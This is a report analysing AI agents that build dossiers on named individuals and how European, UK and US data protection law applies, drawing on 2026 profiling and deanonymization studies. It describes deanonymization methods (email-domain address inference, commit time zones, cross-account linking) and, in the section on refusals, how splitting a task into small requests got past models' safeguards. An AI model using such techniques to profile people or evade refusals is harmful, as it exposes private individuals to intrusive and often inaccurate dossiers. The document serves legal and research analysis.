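# AI research agents that compile dossiers on private individuals, and data protection law

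## What is a dossier-building agent, and which legal ideas does the question turn on?

A dossier-building agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that searches the open web for one named person, links the information it finds and writes it up as a profile. Suppose a recruiter gives the agent an engineer's name and employer and asks how well she would suit a vacancy. The agent runs a series of searches, opens the pages that look relevant and, some minutes later, returns her career history, a list of her conference talks, her likely hobbies, a paragraph on her temperament and a suitability score of 7 out of 10. The engineer has not applied for the job and does not know that anyone has looked her up.

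Companies already sell something close to this. Nyne's *Intelligence Dossier* takes an email address, a LinkedIn link, or a name and company. Nyne says it returns a briefing in 30 to 90 seconds, drawn from more than 50 public sources. The briefing covers the person's career history, social media accounts, inferred hobbies and values, communication style and decision-making patterns, and suggests opening lines for a call. Nyne markets the product to recruiters, sales teams and investors, and lets clients' recruiting software order dossiers directly. It does not advertise a numerical score, but a client could get one by giving the dossier to any general-purpose language model with one further instruction.

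European data protection law lets a private organisation use information about people without their consent if it has a "legitimate interest" in doing so that those people's interests do not outweigh. A company that uses an agent to compile dossiers on employees, executives, job applicants or sales prospects will probably have to rely on that permission. Whether it can depends on what the agent does and on a few legal concepts.

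### Agents, dossiers and scores

A research agent is a language model that plans its own searches, opens pages, keeps notes and writes a report with little human direction. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, defines agents more broadly, as systems that use language models to meet a goal. Its *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) also treats agents as a means, since one agent can serve many uses of personal information. A research agent is therefore neither lawful nor unlawful in itself. The same software might summarise a politician's voting record or look into a job applicant's family.

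In this report, a dossier is a structured profile of one named person, assembled from several sources. A score is a number or grade, based on the dossier, that rates the person on some quality, such as suitability for a job or likelihood of buying. Scores matter because they let a recruiter rank two hundred people without reading all their dossiers.

A search engine returns links, and the user has to open them, decide which ones concern the right person and draw conclusions. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that starts from a full name and an affiliation and completes a profile within ten minutes for under $3. They sort the information such a system can find by how much work it takes to find. Names, email addresses and links to professional pages turn up in an ordinary keyword search. Other facts are never stated but can be inferred from the context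 of a single page. In an example they take from earlier work, a blogger complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the commute and about the price of "34d" in a shop, and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. Hook turns are a feature of Melbourne's roads, 34D is a bra size, and the series dates from the early 1990s, so a language model can infer that the blogger is a woman in Melbourne aged 45 to 50.

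The deepest level in their scheme consists of facts that can be found only by combining sources. For example, a student posts a screenshot of an acceptance email from a computer security conference, with the name blacked out, and says it is a first paper. Another post from the same account praises the food near campus, and the platform shows the city the user is posting from. That city has only one university, and the conference publishes its accepted papers with authors and affiliations. Together, these details reveal the student's name. The recruiter's agent would start with a known name and find an account its owner thought was anonymous, but it would link the details in the same way. The student could check each post separately and not notice the risk.

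A patient human investigator could make the same deductions. The agent is mainly cheaper and faster, which matters a good deal for the law.

The agent also differs from a people-search firm, whose customers look up named individuals in files compiled in advance. Nyne says that older people-search tools return contact details and job titles, whereas its agent researches each dossier afresh. Until a customer requests a dossier, there may be no file on the engineer for her or a regulator to inspect, and no entry that she could ask a firm to remove. The AEPD includes non-repeatable behaviour among the vulnerabilities that come with agents' autonomy, so two requests may also produce different files.

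### The legal concepts

**Personal data.** The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, governs the "processing" of personal data. Processing covers practically anything one can do with information, including looking it up and combining it. Article 4 defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", which includes a guess about someone's temperament as well as their job title. The definition expressly includes people who can be identified only indirectly, so Chen and colleagues understate its scope when they write that the GDPR anchors protection on explicit identifiers.

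Publicly available information can still be personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which national authorities agree common guidance, confirmed this for web scraping, the automated extraction of information from web pages. Under its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), the GDPR applies whenever scraping involves extracting, structuring or storing personal data, even from public sites. The guidelines are a consultation draft about training AI models, and they leave aside data brokers who scrape only to supply others. They therefore bear on dossiers by analogy, though the analogy is close on this point. Nyne tells customers that it uses only publicly available data and "no private or scraped data", but the GDPR has no general exemption for public data, and software that pulls facts from dozens of websites into a stored profile looks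 very much like scraping as the EDPB describes it.

The **data subject** is the person the data are about, here the engineer. The **controller** determines the purposes and means of the processing and has most of the legal duties. A **processor** handles the data on the controller's behalf. The recruiter's firm chooses the target and the reason for looking, which suggests that it is a controller. The vendor's role is less clear. Under the EDPB's draft, a company that scrapes data on a client's documented instructions may be only a processor, while one that sets its own objectives and essential methods is a controller. Two companies that decide these things together share responsibility. These roles depend on the facts, even if the contract labels them differently.

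**The six legal grounds.** Article 6 of the European Union's regulation makes processing lawful only if at least one of six grounds applies:

- the data subject has consented;
- the processing is necessary for a contract with the data subject, or for steps that she has requested before entering one;
- a legal obligation requires it;
- it protects someone's vital interests, in practice usually life or safety;
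- it is necessary for a task in the public interest or the exercise of official authority;
- it is necessary for the legitimate interests of the controller or of someone else, unless the data subject's interests or fundamental rights override them.

Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must signal it by a statement or a clear affirmative act. Someone who does not know about a dossier cannot have consented to it, and publishing a blog or a conference talk does not count as consent either. *mimeo* (2026), a paper on a toolkit that turns experts' public writing into instructions for AI agents, acknowledges in its ethics section that the experts' public material "is not consent for an AI-written profile".

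The contract ground fails for a similar reason, since the engineer has no contract with the recruiter and has requested nothing. An applicant has asked the employer to consider her, so checking the qualifications on her CV might well be a necessary step, but it is much harder to argue that searching for her hobbies and relatives is. The legal obligation ground covers some vetting in regulated professions, and the vital interests and public task grounds are rarely relevant to ordinary hiring or sales. A private company that wants a dossier the person did not request is left with legitimate interest, which requires it to show that its interest is lawful, that it really needs the data, and that the person's own interests do not outweigh its interest.

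**Purpose limitation.** A controller needs more than a legal ground, because the principles in Article 5 apply whichever ground it uses. It must collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and must not later use them in a way incompatible with those purposes. Chen and colleagues give the example of a university newsletter that names scholarship winners to celebrate them. An agent that takes the names as evidence for a hiring score uses them in a way that neither the university nor the students had in mind.

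**Data minimisation** means that the data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. For scraping, the EDPB recommends that a controller define precise collection criteria in advance and filter out categories of data it does not need. This advice is hard to follow in open-ended research, because each page an agent opens leads to further searches and the recruiter cannot know beforehand what they will return. A request to confirm that the engineer holds a certain qualification has a natural stopping point, unlike a request to find out everything about her.

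**Accuracy.** Personal data must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and the controller must take every reasonable step to correct or erase what is wrong. Dossiers are particularly weak on this point because, as the ethics section of *mimeo* notes, a person's web record is partial and dated, and a summary of it can present an abandoned position as current or turn a conditional remark into a rule. The toolkit had already credited one quotation to the wrong source, even though it checks quotations against the original text. The EDPB advises scrapers to use reliable sources, record the date of each item and validate the data before use.

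Article 4 defines **profiling** as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, economic situation, interests and reliability. The recruiter's score of 7 out of 10 is a clear example. An AI-written paragraph on how the engineer makes decisions also evaluates her, so a product can involve profiling without producing a score.

### Practical obscurity and the price of looking

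Practical obscurity, a term from American law, is the protection people have when public facts about them are scattered and hard to gather. In 1989 the United States Supreme Court held that the FBI could refuse to give journalists a man's compiled criminal record, although anyone willing to search courthouse files around the country could have found many of the entries. The Supreme Court thought the compilation more intrusive than the separate records. The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a related conclusion in 2014, when it ruled that a person could require Google to remove certain links from the results for his name. The case concerned a 1998 newspaper notice about a Spanish man's debts. The notice was lawful and could stay online, but the court was concerned with how easily a search for his name brought it up alongside other information about him.

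Both rulings predate software that could read and interpret what it collected. In *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023), the security researcher Bruce Schneier argued that the internet had made it cheap to record where people go and what they buy, but that spying, meaning learning what they say, still depended on human labour. He predicted that AI would remove that limit. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) made the same point in terms of cost in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, arguing that the average person was never worth the effort of an investigation. Their agent matched professional investigators at one-eighteenth of the price.

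They acknowledge that obscurity was never complete. Data brokers have long sold detailed consumer profiles, facial-search services index photographs from across the web, and a skilled investigator could always find someone if a client would pay enough. But more people are now worth investigating. A firm that would once have commissioned a background report only on a prospective chief executive can now afford one on every applicant for a junior post.

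Under Recital 26 of the GDPR (2016), whether a person is identifiable depends on the means reasonably likely to be used to identify them, taking into account the cost, the time required and the technology available. As it becomes cheaper to link online information to people, more of the web becomes personal data. A pseudonymous forum user's posts may not have been personal data for a company with no realistic way of tracing the author, but they may be now. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) showed that an agent could re-identify users of the technology forum Hacker News, with high precision, from their pseudonymous profiles and conversations, and concluded that practical obscurity no longer protects such users. That conclusion may be slightly too strong, since, as CyberScoop noted, the people identified were not trying hard to limit what others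 could learn about them, and for ethical reasons the researchers did not test the method on posters who really were anonymous.

Most of the regulation's other duties don't depend on what a dossier costs. A company owes the engineer the same things whether it pays several hundred dollars for a detective or three dollars for an agent. But data protection authorities rely heavily on complaints, and people don't complain about files they have never heard of. When dossiers were expensive, few organisations could afford to break the rules this way. Now any recruiter or sales team with a subscription to a cheap agent can do so, and the authorities' capacity to check has not grown to match.

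### The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States

In the EU, anyone who processes personal data in the course of business needs a legal ground, even if the data is public. Article 3 of the GDPR extends this requirement to companies outside the EU that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU, so it can apply to an American vendor.

The United Kingdom kept the regulation after leaving the EU and has since amended it, but the definitions of personal data, controller and profiling in the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) remain almost identical to the European ones. Changes in force since February 2026 widen "scientific research" to include commercial technological development that can reasonably be described as scientific. This might help a firm developing a profiling agent but would hardly help a recruiter using one. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025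 also lets controllers process data for "recognised" legitimate interests without the usual balancing. These interests include preventing crime and safeguarding vulnerable people, but not recruitment or sales.

American law generally presumes the opposite, that a company may gather public facts unless a particular statute restricts it. One such statute is the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, which regulates reports that firms sell for use in hiring. But state privacy laws often exempt publicly available information, and the idea that aggregation can itself invade privacy has gained the most acceptance in cases against the government. Paleka and colleagues point to the "mosaic theory", under which courts have treated the long-term tracking of a person's movements as a search under the Fourth Amendment. That amendment binds the police and other public authorities but not private recruiters.

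## What can these agents find, at what cost, and how often are they wrong?

Three studies published in 2026, by Paleka et al., Chen et al. and Lermen et al., measured what a research agent can learn about one person and how much of what it reports is true. Each team built its own agent and ran it mostly on people whose real details the team could check. These figures matter for the law because a regulator assessing a dossier will want to know how intrusive and how accurate it is.

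### How an agent builds a dossier

An agent starts from a few seed facts, such as the engineer's name and employer. A language model turns these into search queries, and an ordinary search engine returns links, each with a snippet of a line or two of text. In the version that Chen and colleagues built, the model then grades each snippet on whether it seems to concern the right person, whether it adds anything to the notes, and whether the page behind it is likely to hold more. The agent opens only the pages whose snippets pass, which saves money because a long page costs far more to process than a snippet.

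The agent cuts each page down to the passages about the target and checks again that they do not concern someone else with the same name. The model uses the remaining passages to update a set of notes, where it may add a fact, replace an old one with a newer one, or delete one that the new page contradicts. It also transcribes any writing in photographs and looks for clues to the location. At the end of each round, the model reviews the notes for gaps and for conclusions it can draw by combining several pages. If the notes show that the engineer studied computer science, the next round may look for her code. Every request to the model includes the seed facts, so that the search does not drift to a namesake. After a set number of rounds, the notes become the profile.

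Lermen and colleagues measured how much it matters that a model does the reading in this loop. They tried to match Hacker News accounts to their owners' LinkedIn profiles, and required 99% of the proposed matches to be right. A technique from before language models, devised to link anonymised Netflix ratings to public IMDb profiles, found 0.1% of the true pairs. Software that summarised the accounts and looked for the most similar summaries found 4.4%. When a language model also read the best candidates and reasoned about which one fitted, the figure rose to 45.1%. That kind of judgement used to take hours of skilled work, and was largely what clients paid investigators for.

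### What the agents found

Paleka and colleagues went furthest into people's private lives, with the consent of the people investigated. The security journalist Antipov (2026) describes their method in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*. The researchers compiled dossiers on about 140 volunteers, giving the agent each person's name and enough detail to rule out namesakes. The agent could use social networks, public registers, websites, photographs and commercial databases, including services that search data from past leaks. It had no access to closed government or corporate systems. The average dossier contained about 12,800 words and 12 photographs.

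The leaked data make it harder to claim that such a dossier uses only public information. Anyone can query the services that supply the data, but the people in a leaked customer file did not choose to publish their details. A company that told its agent to avoid these services would presumably get a less detailed dossier than the volunteers did.

Paleka and colleagues give examples of the agent finding things that volunteers had never published. It put together the dates of one volunteer's relationships and showed that two of them overlapped. The volunteer confirmed this and said it exposed "infidelity I thought was well hidden". The agent worked out another volunteer's home address from the family's email domain, which combined the initials of the street with the house number. It linked a third to a father who was a colonel, although neither of them had written publicly about the connection.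 A fourth dossier described how the volunteer's father had vanished from the family home, which most of the volunteer's friends did not know. The agent also used methods beyond web search, such as guessing at unlisted parts of websites and inferring time zones from the time stamps on programmers' code.

According to Antipov, another dossier contained information about a volunteer's relative in a psychiatric institution. The volunteer had agreed to the investigation, but the relative presumably had not. An employer's agent would raise the same problem with every applicant who has a family, because an open-ended search extends beyond the person named in the request.

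Of the 140 volunteers, 89 read their dossiers in full and filled in a questionnaire. About 80% identified at least one fact they thought would be extremely hard to find, and the median number of surprising findings was 11. About 27% thought the potential harm from disclosure was high. The respondents' median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce a comparable dossier, and 12% doubted that a human specialist could do it at all.

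Chen and colleagues studied a narrower group and counted facts instead of asking for impressions. They picked 30 people at random from the first authors at a recent computer science conference, obtained their consent by email, and gave the agent only each person's full name and main affiliation. They counted each item, such as the city where someone lives or the university they attended, as one fact, and people checked every fact by hand. They ran the same agent on four language models (Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and the Chinese model Qwen3 Coder), and human experts did the task as well. The averages are below, and the column for wrong facts is calculated from the two before it.

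| Who compiled the profile | Facts per person | Share correct | Wrong facts per person | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | about 7 | 21 minutes |
| Agent running on GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | about 5 | 5 minutes |
| Agent running on GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | about 21 | 14 minutes |
| Agent running on Qwen3 Coder | 19 | 78% | about 4 | 2 minutes |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 0 | 18 minutes |

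The gap between the agent's 96 facts and the human experts' 15 is less dramatic than it looks. The experts drew on about 15 web addresses and the agent on 13, but the experts took roughly one fact from each, while the agent took seven or eight. The agent's advantage lay mainly in extracting more from each source, and perhaps in recording more small details. That is still an advantage, since small details can together reveal a good deal about a person.

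Lermen and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, from an account to a name. They collected 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed the links, usernames and other direct identifiers, and gave the agent a description of each user based on their posts. The descriptions kept employers, interests and the names of people the user knew. The agent named 226 of the 338 users correctly (67%), gave a wrong name for 25, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Of the 251 names it gave, 90% were right.

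The researchers also tested the agent on interview transcripts that the AI company Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The transcripts covered 125 scientists, and the researchers ran the agent on the 33 who had talked about their past research. It offered 11 names, and the researchers judged nine of them correct. They had no answer key, so they compared each transcript with the scientist's academic record by hand.

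A recruiter is more likely to discover an anonymous account than to start from one. The agent that Paleka and colleagues built found an anonymous account that at least one volunteer had used for years, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (*AI 已经能开盒所有人*, 2026).

### What a search costs

The claim that agents are 18 times cheaper than professionals comes from a separate test on seven volunteers. Antipov reports that the researchers hired three private investigators, at an average of $72 an hour, to answer 88 questions about the volunteers' families, relationships, homes and other biographical details. The investigators could use their normal tools, paid databases and AI services. In about four hours they answered 55% of the questions correctly, at an average cost of $284 per investigation. The agent reached the same score for $16, about one-eighteenth of that cost.

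That ratio holds only at that score. When the average budget rose to $70 per person, the agent answered 78% of the 88 questions, or about ten for each of the seven people. The investigators got about seven right per person, at some $41 each. The agent's first seven cost a little over $2 each, and the next three cost around $19 each. Obscure facts therefore cost the agent much more than easy ones, but still less than half the investigators' average per answer. The agent also answered 15 questions that none of the three investigators had managed.

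The test put the investigators at a disadvantage because they could not interview anyone, visit places or use certain offline sources, all of which clients pay them to do. With only seven volunteers, one very private person could also shift the scores by several percentage points. The test is therefore evidence of a large saving on online research, but the exact multiple could easily differ with another seven volunteers.

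A second comparison, in 爱范儿, uses the volunteers' estimate of 30 hours. At the investigators' rates, those hours would cost about $2,200, some 22 times the roughly $100 cost of the agent's dossier. This multiple is less reliable than the first, which uses the investigators' actual cost of $284, because the 30 hours are a guess by people who mostly do not investigate others for a living.

Chen and colleagues report that a profile takes ten minutes and costs under $3. That time fits the version running on GPT-4o; the version that found 96 facts took about twice as long. Lermen and colleagues spent between $1 and $4 on each account. The $100 dossier probably cost more because its search went deeper, more than because of any difference in efficiency.

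A firm looking into 200 applicants would pay the investigators about $57,000. The agent would answer the same share of questions for $3,200. The cheapest profiles would cost at most $600 in total, and full 12,800-word dossiers would cost $20,000. Few employers would pay $20,000 to screen applicants for a junior post, so ordinary hiring will probably rely on the cheaper, shallower profiles.

### How dossiers go wrong

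Antipov reports that nearly 97% of the volunteers who responded found at least one mistake in their dossiers, although they rated the accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. In a closer examination of the dossiers on 20 volunteers, about 3% of the claims were false, and it was unclear whether another 2% were right. The dossiers are so long that even a low error rate leaves a mistake in nearly all of them.

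According to 爱范儿, volunteers or researchers judged that 13% of the false statements they assessed could cause serious harm. If a 12,800-word dossier contains 300 separate claims, or about one every 40 words, a 3% error rate makes nine of them false, and about one of the nine could cause serious harm. The figure of 300 is an assumption, and harmful errors may cluster in a few dossiers. Even so, a firm that ordered full dossiers on all its applicants should expect to hold a fair number of false claims that could seriously harm them.

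The agent sometimes attached the wrong identity to the target. In one case, it concluded that a Facebook page a family had made for its cat was the profile of the volunteer's sister. That mistake would do little harm, but confusing the target with a namesake who has a criminal conviction could be disastrous. Checking identity at every step lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because the model is comparing descriptions and two people can fit the same one.

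The risk of a false match grows when the agent looks for something that may not exist. In the Hacker News test, every user had a LinkedIn page. Lermen and colleagues point out that where a true match is unlikely to exist, any guess is likely to be false. Suppose a firm screens 1,000 applicants for pseudonymous accounts, and only 100 have one the agent could trace. At the rates from that test, the agent would link about 67 of the 100 correctly and seven wrongly. If it also guessed wrongly for 7% of the other 900, it would attach strangers' posts to 63 more people. About half of the firm's links would then be false, although nine out of ten of the agent's links in the test were correct. An agent with a stricter threshold would make fewer of these mistakes but miss more of the real accounts. The firm, which would see only the finished dossiers, could not tell which threshold the agent had used.

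Language models also invent facts. When Chen and colleagues asked models about the 30 computer scientists without letting them search the web, GPT-4o made nearly four claims per person, none of them correct. No model working from memory alone got more than 7% of its claims right. Web search helped some products far more than others. With it, 71% of GPT-4o's claims were correct, but only 3% of DeepSeek V3's were. Meta AI's research mode produced 18 claims per person, of which fewer than 1% were correct. A recruiter who types a name into a general chatbot may therefore get a fluent profile that is mostly false.

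An agent's performance also depends on its underlying model and the kind of fact it looks for. The GPT-4.1 version found the most facts, but about 21 of its 101 were wrong. Across Chen and colleagues' 17 categories, its accuracy ranged from 96% or more in some to 21% in the worst. Even with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate of the four models overall, accuracy fell to 59% in one category. An average such as "93% accurate" on a vendor's website would not show this variation.

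Conclusions that go beyond the evidence, such as a judgement about someone's honesty, are harder to catch than a wrong job title because there may be no source page to check them against. According to 爱范儿, an agent wrongly claimed in one dossier that a volunteer had exaggerated their achievements, and the volunteer said that such an accusation could end a career. This could happen if the agent searches for a prize or a post, finds no trace of it and treats the absence as evidence of exaggeration, although many real achievements are not recorded online.

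A dossier may also include old posts or phone numbers that the person has taken down. Chen and colleagues looked at recent incidents and found that AI services that summarise people's posts often kept showing a profile, including phone numbers, after the person had deleted the original.

In one small experiment, deliberate falsehoods gave the agent less trouble than its own mistakes did. 爱范儿 describes how the researchers planted false clues about a single volunteer: they thanked an imaginary girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgments, changed his birth year and home town on social media, and shifted the dates of an internship on LinkedIn. The agent cross-checked its sources and reported that the target was practising mild, deliberate obfuscation. Only the girlfriend clue had any effect, which was to make the agent use another 5% of its budget. So people cannot rely on planting false information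 to protect themselves, though a test on one person cannot show that a more thorough effort would also fail.

All of these errors do more harm in a long and mostly accurate document. A hiring manager who recognises ten true facts about a candidate has little reason to doubt a false eleventh. Antipov similarly warns of the danger when readers treat a detailed and persuasive dossier as verified. The volunteers could correct the record because the researchers had shown them their dossiers. A rejected applicant has a legal right to have false data corrected, but cannot use it without knowing that the dossier exists.

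### When models refuse

Model developers can train their products to decline requests of this kind, and some products did decline in tests by Chen and colleagues. Without web access, Qwen3 Coder refused 97% of the requests to profile the computer scientists, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 70% and GPT-4o refused 10%. With web search switched on, which allowed them to look people up, none of the products tested refused any.

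Refusal rates varied more in the longer "deep research" modes, in which a product runs many searches and writes a report. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused every request in this mode, and the other four products refused none. But when Chen and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model inside their own agent, it refused about 3% of the time. GPT-4o and Qwen3 Coder never refused when they simply had web search, but inside the agent GPT-4o refused 30% of the time and Qwen3 Coder about 17%.

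The most likely explanation for Gemini's change of behaviour is that an agent divides the work into small requests, such as grading a snippet or summarising a page, none of which looks like an investigation of a private person. Lermen and colleagues describe earlier research that got past models' safeguards by splitting a task in this way. Their own agent, which did not split the task, refused or gave no answer for 22 of the 33 scientists, but they do not report refusals and missing answers separately. Refusal rates therefore depend on how a developer sets up a model as well as on the model itself. A company that buys a finished chatbot may meet refusals that a company with its own agent would rarely encounter.

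爱范儿 reports that 42% of the volunteers thought an AI assistant should usually refuse to profile a person, 14% thought it should usually help, and the rest chose neither. In a separate survey of 60 people by Chen and colleagues, respondents found a profile more invasive when it combined several sources than when it contained only what a simple search would return. Their answers on whether investigating someone's public information is an invasion of privacy ranged from "not an invasion" to "severe invasion".

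### From volunteers to ordinary people

None of the three groups of subjects was representative of the public. Chen and colleagues chose computer scientists because their publications, affiliations and professional profiles are easy to find and check, and they call this a "worst-case" environment. The 96 facts per person are therefore close to an upper limit. An agent may find nearly as many about a senior engineer or a well-known executive, but almost certainly not about a warehouse worker with a common name and a locked Instagram account.

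Lermen and colleagues also acknowledge that their Hacker News users were much easier to identify than most people who post under a pseudonym. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, the agent identified between 25% and 52%, and between 72% and 90% of the names it gave were right. In another test, software tried to match accounts belonging to the same people across different film forums on Reddit. At the 99% standard it found 2.8% of the pairs, against 45.1% for Hacker News and LinkedIn. People who talk only about films reveal far less about themselves than people who talk about their work. Lermen and colleagues argue that their method's low rate of wrong guesses should carry over to the average account even though its success rate does not. That seems right for an account whose owner can be found, but less so for a search in which most people have no account to find.

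The volunteers Paleka and colleagues recruited come closest to the people a recruiter or sales team would look up, but they may not be typical. The clues the agent used, such as programmers' time stamps and a paper's acknowledgments, suggest that at least some were programmers or academics. Relying on consent may also have biased the sample. People with a lot to hide have a reason to stay away, so the study may understate how damaging a dossier can be. People who are relaxed about privacy probably post more and are easier to research, so the study may overstate how much an agent would find on everyone else. About a third of the volunteers did not complete the questionnaire, and their dossiers may have been better or worse than the rest.

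A small online footprint offers incomplete protection, since relatives, employers, clubs and public registers also publish information about people. For example, neither the colonel nor the colonel's child had disclosed their connection. A small footprint may also make the dossier less accurate. When the web holds little about someone, more of the search results concern other people, and the agent has fewer reliable facts to check them against. The studies do not measure this directly, but it would be unwise to apply the 3% error rate to applicants with sparse records and common names.

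Chen and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, so newer agents are probably more accurate than the study's figures indicate, and its refusal rates are a poor guide to products now on sale. The same applies, to a lesser degree, to the results of Lermen and colleagues, whose models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, according to iTnews' *AI can unmask online users for just a few dollars each*.

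These accuracy figures all concern facts that somebody could confirm or deny, such as an address, a degree or a former partner. They do not cover the engineer's suitability score of 7 out of 10, which could fail to predict her performance even if every fact about her were correct. To test such scores, a researcher would have to track how well the people who were hired did the job, and would have no comparable record for the rejected applicants.

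## When does European data protection law apply to a dossier, and who answers for it?

The engineer has rights under the GDPR over a false statement in a dossier only if the regulation applies to that dossier, and she can use those rights only if she knows which company has to honour them. The regulation does not apply to purely personal or household activities. EU countries must relax it for journalism and for academic, artistic and literary expression, and it covers firms outside Europe only in certain circumstances. These limits don't help a recruiter in Europe much, but an American vendor has a better argument that the regulation does not cover it.

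### Dates, neighbours and landlords

The GDPR's household exemption covers an individual acting "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Recital 18 gives correspondence, address books and social networking as examples, and excludes anything connected with a profession or business.

The leading case on the household exemption is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-101/01 Bodil Lindqvist* (2003). Lindqvist, who helped prepare people for Communion in a Swedish parish, set up web pages at home for parishioners awaiting confirmation. The pages also described her colleagues and mentioned that one had injured her foot. She argued that she had no commercial purpose, according to Mondaq's *The first ECJ interpretation of the Data Privacy Directive*. The court held that the exemption could not cover data she had put on the internet for an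 indefinite number of people. It was interpreting the GDPR's predecessor, whose exemption had almost the same wording.

In 2014 the court denied the exemption to František Ryneš, even though he had published nothing. After repeated attacks on his family, he had fixed a camera to his house in the Czech Republic. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the house opposite, and he gave the police footage of two suspects. The court reasoned that a camera covering public space points outwards from the private setting of the person using it, but added that his wish to protect his family and property could still count as a legitimate interest.

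Someone who has an agent profile a date, reads the result and deletes it is probably exempt. Recital 18 expressly includes online activity, and the search concerns one person whom the user has a personal reason to look up. The camera in the Ryneš case, by contrast, recorded everyone who passed on a public footpath. One could still argue from Ryneš that the agent also reaches outside the home, and that a dossier on a stranger's relatives and past relationships is far more intrusive than such footage. But that reasoning would also remove the exemption from anyone who looks up an old schoolfriend. The CJEU has not ruled on a search of this kind.

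The same goes for a single search on a neighbour, but an agent that checks on the neighbour every week looks much more like the camera in Ryneš. A tenant who investigates a landlord before renting a home also has a personal reason, whereas a landlord who investigates a tenant is running a business, however small, and cannot use the exemption.

Posting the file publicly ends the household exemption. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 6 November 2003, C-101/01, Lindqvist* explains that a publication open to an unlimited public leaves the protected personal sphere. Showing the file to a sister or a close friend almost certainly does not end the exemption. A residents' chat group with 150 members is a harder case, because nobody really controls who joins or what they forward. The number of readers is probably not the only test. Someone who sends the dossier to the neighbour's employer has told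 one person, but has taken the matter out of private life and into the neighbour's job. An employer that keeps and uses the file becomes a controller itself.

The household exemption protects the user, not the company that supplies the tool. According to Recital 18, the regulation still applies to those who provide the means for household processing, so the date who was researched might have a complaint against the vendor even without one against the person who ordered the search. The AEPD leaves domestic use out of its guide to agents but notes that it may also raise compliance questions. Laws on stalking, harassment and defamation apply whether or not the exemption does.

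### Journalism and other expression

Article 85 requires each EU country to exempt journalism, and academic, artistic and literary expression, from parts of the GDPR where this is necessary to protect free expression. In 2008 the CJEU held that an activity could be journalistic if its object was to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public, whatever the medium. The case concerned Satakunnan Markkinapörssi, a Finnish company that had published income and asset figures for about 1.2 million people from public tax records. An associated company let customers order a named person's figures by text message. The court's broad definition left some room for a people-search firm to argue that its work was journalism.

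The CJEU's *ND v Legal Newsdesk Sweden AB* (2026) removes most of that room. Legal Newsdesk runs Lexbase, a database where anyone who pays can look up people who have been through the Swedish criminal courts. ND, who was convicted in 2011, asked the company to erase his data. The company erased it only later, under its own retention policy, and he sued for 300,000 kronor (about €26,000). Legal Newsdesk replied that the Swedish authorities had given the database a certificate of constitutional protection. Under Swedish law, the certificate displaced the GDPR, so ND could sue only for defamation, which is of little use when the record is true.

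The CJEU held that data processing has a journalistic purpose only if it aims to inform the public and follows journalists' ethical codes. Someone must first have verified the factual allegations, and must also have edited the material or at least released it under an editorial policy. A publisher can still qualify if it charges money, works online or covers criminal convictions. The Swedish court still has to check the facts, but Lexbase appeared to fail the test because it sold unedited judgments to anyone and nothing showed that it was subject to those codes.

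A dossier sold to a recruiter does not meet the conditions because it goes to one client and not to the public. Verification would also be a problem, since nearly all the volunteers who responded to Paleka and colleagues found a mistake in their own dossier. A vendor could say that its agent, unlike Lexbase, selects and rewrites material, but editing is only one of the conditions.

A reporter who uses an agent to investigate a minister has a much stronger claim to the journalistic exemption. The CJEU has held that journalism includes the work needed for publication, even gathering information that the journalist later leaves out. A long dossier behind a short article can therefore qualify if the reporter verifies the allegations. The exemptions differ from country to country and go only as far as free expression requires, so the reporter may still have to comply with parts of the GDPR.

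The ruling also limits how far governments can protect people-search firms from the GDPR. Governments may not exempt processing for purposes other than journalism and academic, artistic or literary expression, even in the name of freedom of information. They also may not substitute defamation law for the GDPR's own remedies, which include complaining to the regulator and claiming compensation.

### Firms outside Europe

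A recruiter in Dublin must comply with the GDPR even if the agent, its vendor and the vendor's servers are all in the United States. Under Article 3, the regulation covers the activities of any organisation's establishment in the EU. It covers an organisation with no establishment there only when that organisation offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. The regulation may therefore apply to the recruiter but not to the vendor.

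French and Italian regulators have disagreed about how this rule applies to Lusha, an American company. Its browser extension shows customers the phone number and work email of a person whose LinkedIn or Salesforce profile they are viewing. Part of Lusha's data came from phone apps that copied their users' address books with the users' consent, according to Vigo Avocats' *Newsletter Protection des données et Cybercriminalité* (2023).

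The French authority, the CNIL, investigated Lusha after complaints and closed the case in December 2022. It found that Lusha was a controller but that Article 3 did not cover it. Inside Privacy's *French CNIL finds GDPR not applicable to a US company* sets out the reasons. Lusha had no establishment in the EU, and it offered its services to its customers, not to the people whose details it sold. It also did not monitor anyone's behaviour, because it only supplied contact details and helped customers spot fraudulent profiles. The CNIL held that monitoring depends on the purpose of the processing, particularly any later behavioural analysis or profiling. Establishment alone can decide such a case. KASPR, a French company with a similar extension and about 160 million contacts, could not raise this defence, and the CNIL fined it, as the EDPB's *Data scraping* records.

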